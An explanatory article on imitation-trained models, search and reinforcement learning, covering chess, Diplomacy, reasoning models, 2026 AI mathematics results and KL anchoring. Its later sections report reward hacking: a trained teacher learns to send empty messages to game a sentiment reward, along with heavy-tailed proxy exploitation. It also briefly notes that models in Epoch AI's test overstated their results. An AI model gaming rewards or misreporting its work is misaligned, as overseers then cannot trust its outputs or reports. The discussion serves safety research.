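In chess, researchers can measure a program's strength separately from its resemblance to human play. The nine Maia programs each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how often each program's first choice matched the move a person played. Each Maia was most accurate for players rated near its own band, and its peak accuracy was between 51% and 53%.

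Weakening a strong program did not have this effect. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched and which players it was predicting. The version that searched furthest ahead was generally the best at predicting even weak players, although it played far better than they did. The most accurate version of Leela, an open-source program that learned from self-play, matched 46%.

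Later programs use a single network and take the players' ratings as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) was the first in the Maia series to do so. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which takes as input all the earlier moves of a game and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Maia-3 (2026) uses the current position and the seven before it. Monroe and colleagues compared the programs on 884,049 positions from online games.

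| Program | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, beat the first two Maias, possibly because its input included the earlier moves. Monroe and colleagues also trained the Maia-3 design on games that Leela had played against itself. Leela then won several tournaments that included Stockfish. Similar networks can therefore produce humanlike or superhuman play, depending on the games they learn from and whether they search.

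Imitation alone works less well for strong players. The developers of Maia reported that every version outplayed the people it had learned from. But Jacob and colleagues estimate from Lichess results that the strongest version is hundreds of rating points weaker than the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in the fastest games. They suggest that strong players plan ahead, and that a network that chooses moves without searching can't fully reproduce this.

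### When search makes play more human

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search reduced Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, but Jacob and colleagues found that search could raise accuracy. The difference seems to come from how strongly the search favors moves that people would play.

Both teams used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, the program follows the move with the highest value of

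$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

N(s, a) counts how often the program has already tried move a in position s, and Q(s, a) is the average value it found there. The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play and the program has seldom tried. After 16 tries in a position, an untried move that people play 1% of the time gets a bonus of 0.04c. A move that people play 40% of the time still gets 0.16c, even if nine of those tries went to it. When the line reaches a new position, the program estimates its value and updates the averages. When the search ends, the program prefers the moves it has tried most. The larger c is, the closer the program stays to human play and the less the values affect its choice.

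The table shows how often the program matched human moves with 50 tries per move.

| Imitation policy | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved predictions more for stronger players, and the best c for them was lower. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted people's moves better. Up to a point, making the program stronger also made it play more like people, because it stopped making mistakes that those players would have noticed.

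Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested this explanation on much stronger players. Matilda gives a second network Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trains it to correct Maia-3's predictions. Carlson first had to remove accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts made up at least three-quarters of the data above a rating of 3000 and would have made Stockfish appear to predict human moves extremely well.

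For players rated 2500 to 2600, the share of moves predicted correctly barely changed, from 62.4% to 62.5%. For the 105 players above 3000, it rose from 61.1% to 68.4%, partly because Matilda also learned individual players' styles. An otherwise identical version of Matilda without Stockfish's evaluations hardly improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

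In Go, search improved predictions of professionals' moves about as much in games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, as in games from 2025. It did not improve predictions for strong amateurs. The older games suggest that professionals were not just memorizing moves that computers recommend. Most likely, the best players calculate well enough to find many of those moves themselves.

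### Four hundred points from a few different moves

Allie provides the clearest comparison of playing strength and resemblance to human play. Its network learned from 91 million human games and never from a chess engine. It searches more lines in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50 tries per move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

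Without search, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With search, it performed at 2528, a gain of almost 400 points. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that advantage scores about 90%. Yet the share of human moves it matched rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Using the same amount of search on every move gave a rating of 2318, so part of the gain came from varying the amount of search between moves. Always choosing the most probable move gave only 2260. Across all levels, Allie's rating differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 points with search and 127 without it.

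A rating of 2500 is higher than 99.6% of Lichess players have, so Allie outplayed most of the people whose games it learned from, though not the best. The extra strength came from looking ahead with a value estimate that Allie learned from the results of human games.

How often a chess program matches human moves is a poor measure of its strength, because most positions have an obvious move or several good ones. Even the strongest version of Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 63% of positions. Someone checking a superhuman program's moves one at a time would find most of them ordinary. Similarly, Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy did not notice that they were playing a machine, even though it scored twice as much as they did.

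### How much λ limits

The piKL rule limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the imitation policy. If the best and worst actions differ in value by D, the limit is a factor of $e^{D/\lambda}$. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 0.1 the factor for a single decision is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Jacob and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence settles at no more than D/λ, here 10 nats. A developer can adjust λ continuously, but the bound loosens exponentially as λ falls. Like the other bounds on single decisions, it also multiplies across the decisions in a long game.

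The strongest programs used values of λ so low that the bound barely constrained them. With λ = 0.0001, Diplodocus would prefer an action that people choose a billion times less often than another if it raised the expected score by 0.2 percentage points. Cicero, which picked the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ ln τ(a) with λ = 0.003, would need a gain of about six percentage points to do the same. At such low values, the penalty does little more than settle close decisions. These programs still cooperated well with people, probably because they expected humanlike play from others and because their value estimates came from training with humanlike partners.

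The list of candidate actions can limit a program more tightly than λ does. In the piKL experiments by Jacob and colleagues, the program could choose only from actions sampled from the imitation policy, so an action to which that policy gave a one-in-a-billion chance would almost never be available. Diplodocus drew its candidates from a network that self-play had already changed, so its list could include actions that the imitation policy would almost never choose.

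Chess search has a weaker penalty than piKL. Monte Carlo tree search approximately maximizes value minus λ KL(τ‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order. As in cross-entropy training, adding moves that people never play then costs little. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier example of a move worth 1 more than the others, with λ = 0.2. This formula gives the move a probability of about 80%, whether people play it 1% of the time or once in a billion times. Under piKL, the one-in-a-billion move would have a probability of 1 in 7 million.

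Jacob and colleagues write that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical for their purposes, which were playing well and predicting ordinary human moves accurately, but it is critical for rare behavior. In practice, a program with 50 tries per move would probably never examine a one-in-a-billion move, because the bonus for trying it is almost zero, but that protection comes from the small amount of search rather than the penalty.

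## Reasoning models and what reinforcement learning adds

Best-of-n needs many samples for every question because it leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also samples many answers and checks them, but it then trains the model on the results, so a single attempt succeeds more often. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering. The company DeepSeek described an influential early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out abilities it acquired by imitating people.

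### Learning from checked answers

The method needs questions with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with unit tests. In DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model first writes several answers to the same question. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group as a whole:

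$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. $A_i$ is an advantage, as in advantage-weighted regression, but the group's average replaces the network that predicted the usual reward. Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\,A_i$$

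where q is the question, $o_i$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. This makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The full formula also limits the size of each update and charges a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The updated model then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

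DeepSeek used groups of 16. The table shows the advantages for different numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare correct answer has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% do.

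Practice on easier problems can still bring harder ones within reach. If a problem needs nine steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, the model will solve it about once in a billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model will solve it about once in 512 attempts. About 3% of groups of 16 attempts will then contain a correct answer for training to reinforce.

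### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. Training after pretraining included no worked solutions by people. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and rewarded it only for correctness and for using the right format. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both of these higher scores are well above the average human contestant's. On the programming site Codeforces, R1-Zero's estimated rating was higher than 80% of human participants' ratings, and the final model, DeepSeek-R1, was rated above 96% of them. R1 therefore outperformed most people who practice such problems, but not the best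 of them.

During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not set out to teach it these habits, but they built on what it had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including reasoning. It also says that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had learned partly by imitating other AI systems.

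DeepSeek also tried training on examples before reinforcement learning. A version that imitated a few thousand conversational solutions scored only 59% on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74%.

R1-Zero also began mixing English and Chinese within a single solution, which human writers rarely do. The reward did not discourage this, because it checked only the answer and its format. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the solutions easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

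### Base models catch up

According to the elicitation view, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It compared base models, or sometimes instruction-tuned models, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

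The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at different points in training. Each figure is the share of 821 competition problems that the model solved in at least one of the given number of attempts.

| Training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both changes can happen at once. Suppose the base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1%. Training raises the first to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model solves both problems 92% of the time, while the trained model never solves the second.

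On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 within the number of attempts allowed. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

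In these experiments, the trained models offered little that the base models could not match with a few hundred attempts, but this may not be true of all reinforcement learning. The run in the table used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change the result. They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise the share of problems the model could solve, even with many attempts.

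### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model produce already likely solutions more often, a better way of sampling should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model's solutions can start with step A or step B. Step A leads to one solution, with a probability of 40%, and step B leads to three, with a probability of 20% each. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of each first step to the fourth power (0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B), so the model starts with B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power (0.4⁴ for the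 one from A and 0.2⁴ for each of the three from B), so the model starts with A 84% of the time. It therefore avoids first steps that look promising but lead only to mediocre solutions.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened probabilities. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The program usually keeps the more probable version, but accepts the less probable one often enough for the finished texts to follow the sharpened probabilities. It makes ten attempts for each block of 192 tokens. The process needs no verifier or further training, but generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

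The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On the mathematics test, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and a lower temperature alone achieved 67%. Since neither method gives the model new information, much of the skill must already have been in the base model. A version of power sampling from *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 tests and ran 7 to 40 times as fast.

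These problems were fairly easy, though, and their solutions averaged fewer than 700 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero more than 32,000. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens and found no consistent gain from power sampling. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems. Always choosing the most probable token solved 16.7% and 13.3%, although those figures come from one attempt at each year's 30 problems. With a model twice as large, power sampling did worse than both ordinary sampling and always choosing the most probable token.

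Power sampling also made the model more likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space. The share of AIME solutions that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. One likely reason is that repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text also favors repetition. Power sampling relies on probable solutions being correct, and that seems to be less true of long, difficult problems.

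### Borrowing four percent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for the places where reinforcement learning changes a solution. They ran Qwen3-4B's base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning side by side on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each step, they compared each model's most likely next token. If the two tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model, and if not, they took it from the trained model. The two tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

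| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Using the trained model's choices recovered 90.5% of the improvement on a single attempt. The opening word "Alright", which the trained model nearly always used, recovered about 35% by itself. It may work by conditioning the model towards careful reasoning, if texts that begin this way often contain it. The 35% is rough because the base model's score varied between about 8% and 10% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%.

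The later choices added more than the opening did. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed every time, three-quarters of the changes replaced one ordinary word with another, and less than 3% were openings or pauses such as "wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule at places where the trained model often used it lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. The model evidently has to learn when to check its work, because checking at the wrong time interrupts reasoning that was going well.

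Four percent also amounts to about 250 borrowed tokens per solution, since the solutions averaged 6,200 tokens, and each borrowed token influenced what the base model wrote next. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly found that power sampling departs from the base model mainly at a few decision points where the base model is unsure. Finding these points seems easier than knowing what to write there.

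The experiment shows that the trained model's choices contain useful information that the base model's own preferences do not, but not that the base model could never have made those choices. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The two combined solved 67.5%, but their lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found reasoning that was unavailable to the base model.

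But their result does weaken one argument for the elicitation view. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a low perplexity, but perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains ten to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Compared with a solution in which those ten tokens were certain, its perplexity is only 7% higher, but the base model is 10³⁰ times less likely to write it.

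### Training beyond the base model's reach

Liu, Diao and colleagues concluded in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning, if it continues for long enough, can train a model to solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with many attempts. But in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), longer training sometimes caused a sudden drop in programming scores, or brought no further gain while the KL divergence jumped. The researchers restored progress by replacing the reference policy with a more recent version of the model.

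Such a study can show that the trained model solves more problems than the base model in the same number of attempts, but it can't rule out that the base model would catch up if given more attempts. Long training also takes a lot of computing power, which developers could have used to give the base model those extra attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix the lack of feedback when every answer in a group fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to see which it could solve. They then chose ten problems it had solved only after many attempts and ten it had just failed to solve, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to them. After that, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and they repeated the whole process three times.

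Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability may have come partly from the teacher, because Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model raises this share. But 20 solutions per round could not have covered most of the test problems, so the models must have applied what they learned to other problems. The study shows that a little outside help can remove the limit, but not that a model can remove it by trial and error alone.

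### Within the base model's reach, but beyond people's

The dispute is about how a trained model compares with its base model. That comparison gives little evidence about whether either can outperform people, partly because researchers test both on problems that people have already solved. The people who write AIME problems, for example, know the answers. Even if reinforcement learning gave a model entirely new ways to solve such problems, the model would still be finding answers that people already knew.

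A model could also produce something new to people without learning anything fundamentally new itself. Suppose a base model would write a valid proof of some unproved conjecture once in a billion attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a hundred. On the elicitation view, the model has learned nothing fundamentally new because it could already produce the proof, even though no mathematician has written it and perhaps none would have.

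An imitation policy can give such a proof some probability because each step may resemble something people have written, even if nobody has put the steps in that order. Similarly, a maze learner finds a route that no demonstrator took. However, saying that the base model "could" produce something means very little unless we specify the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Their limit of a few hundred to about a thousand attempts is a reasonable test of what developers can sample in practice, but a proof with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would almost certainly not appear within that limit.

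Training could make a one-in-a-billion dangerous act common in the same way. So even if reinforcement learning only brings out what is already in the base model, rare dangerous behavior is still a reason for concern.

### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model can outperform people. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map can be undone by another. Several independent mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, Quanta Magazine reported that AI had found a mathematical object that could not exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, but a model that only repeated experts' published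 views would have given the same answer as the paper.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts included computer-checkable proofs, all of which the programmer Neal McBurnett checked for internal consistency (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

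The strongest evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

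Generations of mathematicians had worked on the problem without finding a proof, even though they could build on one another's published work. Comparing an AI system with them is therefore close to the hardest test, a comparison with all the demonstrators working as a team. Human ability no longer limits what AI systems can help to prove.

It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the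 argument, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's manuscripts are less famous but better evidence of what a model can do with little human help.

An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis also needed little guidance. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude raised the best known lower bound on a closely related quantity from 41.6% to 67.2% but did not prove the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

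### What the companies have disclosed

Anyone can check the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge has outlined how the idea developed. But Alpöge has not said how much computing power the work took, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The published accounts also don't separate the effects of imitation, reinforcement learning, repeated attempts and human guidance. Without access to the base models, outside researchers can't repeat Yue and colleagues' test on these problems.

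That test may not suit such long proofs anyway. Suppose a model writes each line of a 17-million-line proof correctly 99.999% of the time. It would complete the whole proof without an error about once in 10⁷⁴ attempts. If a checker tested each line as the model wrote it, the model could correct its roughly 170 errors one by one. Nobody outside the project knows whether Claude worked this way, but the example shows how feedback can make a practically impossible output achievable without changing the model.

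A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof appeared without a written paper and that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages. A few days later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Alpöge and Claude have since released a far shorter version, but at 76,000 lines it is still long for a human reader.

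### Inventing a training method

Models have been much less successful at inventing machine learning methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to improve on an existing method for training AI systems. People had recently found a better one that neither model had seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

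Epoch AI set a high standard by comparing the models with a successful human invention rather than with what a typical researcher would have found on the same budget. Still, Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, so success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other research.

One likely reason is that feedback is expensive. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. A training method can be tested, but each test means training a model, and the result may depend partly on chance. R1-Zero learned from millions of answers that a program could check almost immediately, while a few thousand dollars pays for far fewer training experiments. The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their reports. A proof checker would reject a false claim automatically, but people had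 to compare these reports with the experiments.

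## Reinforcement learning held close to an imitation policy

Reinforcement learning can make a rare output common, whether that output is a valid proof or a way of cheating on the reward. To discourage cheating, developers often charge the new policy for its KL divergence from the imitation policy it started as, or cap that divergence. This is KL anchoring. With a charge of λ per nat, training maximizes

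$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

which is the piKL objective applied to training instead of search. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe anchoring as standard for the leading language models of the time. The idea is that people almost never do certain things, so the imitation policy seldom does them either, and a policy that stays close to it should be about as safe. They argue that this reasoning fails for advanced systems, and they found a mild version of the failure in an experiment.

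### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used Mixtral, an open base model, to continue a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The researchers trained a small network to adjust Mixtral's next-token probabilities for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate program scored the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received that score as a reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. A student's cheerfulness may well be a sign of good teaching, but a teacher should not pursue it above everything else.

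The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, as developers usually do. The teacher either found a strategy whose rewards far outweighed the penalty, or learned nothing because the penalty was too high. The researchers therefore built a cap on the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral into the network, which calculates before each token how much of the remaining allowance to use. The cap was 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

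The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then tended to reply with empty messages too. The scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more.

It used most of its allowed divergence from Mixtral on the first few replies. Suppose Mixtral gives the first empty reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 20, the third 1 in 2, and each later one 99%. Producing the first three every time adds 6.9 + 3.0 + 0.7 = 10.6 nats of divergence, but the next 50 add only 0.5 nats in total, because Mixtral is by then very likely to produce empty replies too. The teacher limited to 10 nats could not guarantee empty replies or use single spacing, but it still used nearly all of its allowed divergence to move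 the conversation towards empty replies.

When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the same total budgets, the teacher had fewer nats for each token, yet it gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. Once the conversation has gone silent, extra length only adds more silence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

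They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher named first.

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

More training against the reward made the teacher worse, and the margins of error, at most about five percentage points, are too small to change that result. But the experiment included only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

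The silent teacher's distance from real people is harder to estimate. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if Mixtral shows it at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student in this way, so they estimate that the policy is more than 10 nats from the demonstrators. That is plausible for real conversations, but Mixtral learned from all kinds of written text. This may include blank dialogue exercises that give only the speakers' names, where an empty reply is normal, so some of the silence may be accurate imitation of those exercises.

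### What a budget of nats can buy

To show some behavior every time, a policy has to spend ln(1/p) nats, where p is the behavior's probability under the imitation policy. Twenty nats are enough for anything more likely than one in 485 million. A smaller budget can still make a very rare event frequent. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from p to q is to multiply the probability of every output that contains it by the same factor and scale down the rest, which costs

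$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to q = 47.8% with a KL divergence from the imitation policy of 6.25 − 0.34, or 5.9 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples from the imitation policy has at most the same KL divergence, but it can make no output more than 1,000 times as likely, so it can raise the event's probability to at most 0.1%.

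| Probability under the imitation policy | Highest with best-of-1,000 | Highest with a cap of 5.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 31% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 23% |

If an event is a million times rarer under the imitation policy, it is also a million times rarer under best-of-1,000, but the highest probability the cap allows only halves. The last column is a worst case, which training reaches only if using the whole budget on that event earns the most reward.

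An event's reward can be so large that a tiny part of the budget is enough to raise the average reward substantially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards equal to an output's true quality plus an error. They found that the outcome depends largely on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Stock market returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

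Suppose the chance that a proxy overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. It then overrates one output in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average proxy score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy can get the same 10 points by producing outputs that the proxy overrates by more than a million points just once in 100,000 attempts, which lowers the divergence to 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for heavy-tailed rewards, the average proxy score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so true quality hardly improves.

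If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, an error above 1,000 points is so improbable that the trained policy would have to diverge from the imitation policy by about 5,000 nats to produce one in 1% of outputs. When errors are light-tailed like this and unrelated to true quality, letting the trained policy move further from the imitation policy does improve the outputs. But if the proxy makes its largest errors on mediocre outputs, strong optimization can select those outputs even when the errors are light-tailed.

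Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models badly overrated. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the imitation policy by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny share of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that are overrated even more. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap alone doesn't make anchoring work. The silent teacher's reward, for example, could never exceed 1 per reply.

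### Behavior that an imitator can't rule out

The calculations so far measure how far a new policy is from the imitation policy, but it may be much farther from people. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose people never do X, and the imitation policy does it 0.1% of the time. The divergence from people to the imitation policy is only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitation policy has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Nothing prevents this, because imitation training keeps only the divergence from people to the imitation policy small.

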